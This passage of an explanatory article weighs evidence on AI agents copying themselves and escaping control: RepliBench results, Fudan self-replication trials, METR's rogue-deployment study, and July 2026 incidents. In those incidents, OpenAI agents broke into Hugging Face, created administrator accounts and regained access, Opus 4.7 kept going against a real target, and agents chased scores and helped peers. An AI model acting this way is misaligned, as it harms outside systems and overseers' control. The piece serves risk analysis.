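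The institute's earlier benchmark, RepliBench, tests whether models can get hold of a model's files, obtain money and computing power, install the model on new machines, and keep it running there. In April 2025 the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding within ten attempts on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks, but on only nine when the institute used the hardest version of each. Models still had trouble passing identity checks and setting up copies that would last.

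An agent would also have to complete these stages in a row, so the chances multiply, as they did for AutoGPT's steps. With four stages and no retries, a 60% success rate at each stage gives about a 13% chance of completing all four, compared with one in 160,000 at a 5% success rate. The improvement therefore matters, even though copying remains unlikely.

Copying alone can be easy. Researchers at Fudan University reported in December 2024 that two openly available models had made working copies of themselves, one in 50% of trials and the other in 90%. But the researchers had told the models to copy themselves, and the models' files were already on the computer. An agent built on a company's closed model would first have to steal very large files that the company guards.

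METR's *Frontier Risk Report* (May 2026), a pilot study with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, examined a less demanding possibility, a "rogue deployment", in which agents run without their company's knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents of February and March plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a minimal rogue deployment.

The events of July came close to this. For about 11 days, agents attacked other systems while nobody at OpenAI understood what they were doing. They created 22 administrator accounts, which OpenAI later had to remove. On 19 July, agents running a different model regained administrator access using material that the earlier agents had left behind.

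The agents didn't outlast their runs. Their models ran on OpenAI's computers, and activity at Hugging Face fell sharply on 12 July, when many of the runs ended. OpenAI's account of the damage includes no theft of a model's own files. Anthropic likewise states that Claude never copied itself elsewhere in the three incidents the company reported in July. Mythos 5 tried to find money to pay for a phone number it needed for an email account, but it failed and used a free email service instead.

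### Human error or a predicted failure?

Most known cases of agents exceeding their authority come from AI companies' own training and testing, often with safeguards turned off. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* blames the test supply chain rather than the models, because the same partner had built all four of Anthropic's faulty tests. OpenAI found that its normal product instructions and scaffold could make a model over 100 times less likely to attack outside systems during ExploitGym. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells Claude to carry out a cyberattack.

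Human error explains how Claude reached real companies, but not why Opus 4.7 continued after identifying its target as real, or why the three models in the July report responded differently after the same kind of mistake. It explains even less at OpenAI, where the agents got out by finding previously unknown flaws. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) accepts that the agents' actions were "misaligned" with the goals of their tasks.

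Bengio and colleagues also warned that well-meaning developers could set the wrong goal by mistake. OpenAI gave its agents impossible tasks and a score to earn, and they pursued the score. The boat that circled for points did the same, but it could act only within its game.

The incidents give much less support to the fear that agents will develop ambitions of their own. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task in any of its cases. The agents at OpenAI are harder to interpret, because some ran experiments to get information for the others that were likely to ruin their own chances of passing. METR found that the agents' reasoning showed a general inclination to help "peers". OpenAI thinks this grew out of training that rewarded agents for working together, which would make it another side effect of training rather than a wish for power.

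It is also hard to say how often agents behave this way. The three incidents that Anthropic reported in July involved six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. That is a very low rate, but many of those agents may never have come across a real target. The 80% and 30% rates from Anthropic's simulation are better estimates of what these models do when they have the opportunity, though the simulation was designed to tempt them.

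One of METR's investigators, writing in a personal capacity for Planned Obsolescence, called the Hugging Face attack a major warning shot that might be the last. The attack is strong evidence that agents can exceed their authority, cooperate without permission and break into a well-defended company. But Bengio and colleagues had warned of systems that people would find hard to stop, and in July the attack ended within three days, once many of the runs were over and the company had cut off access.
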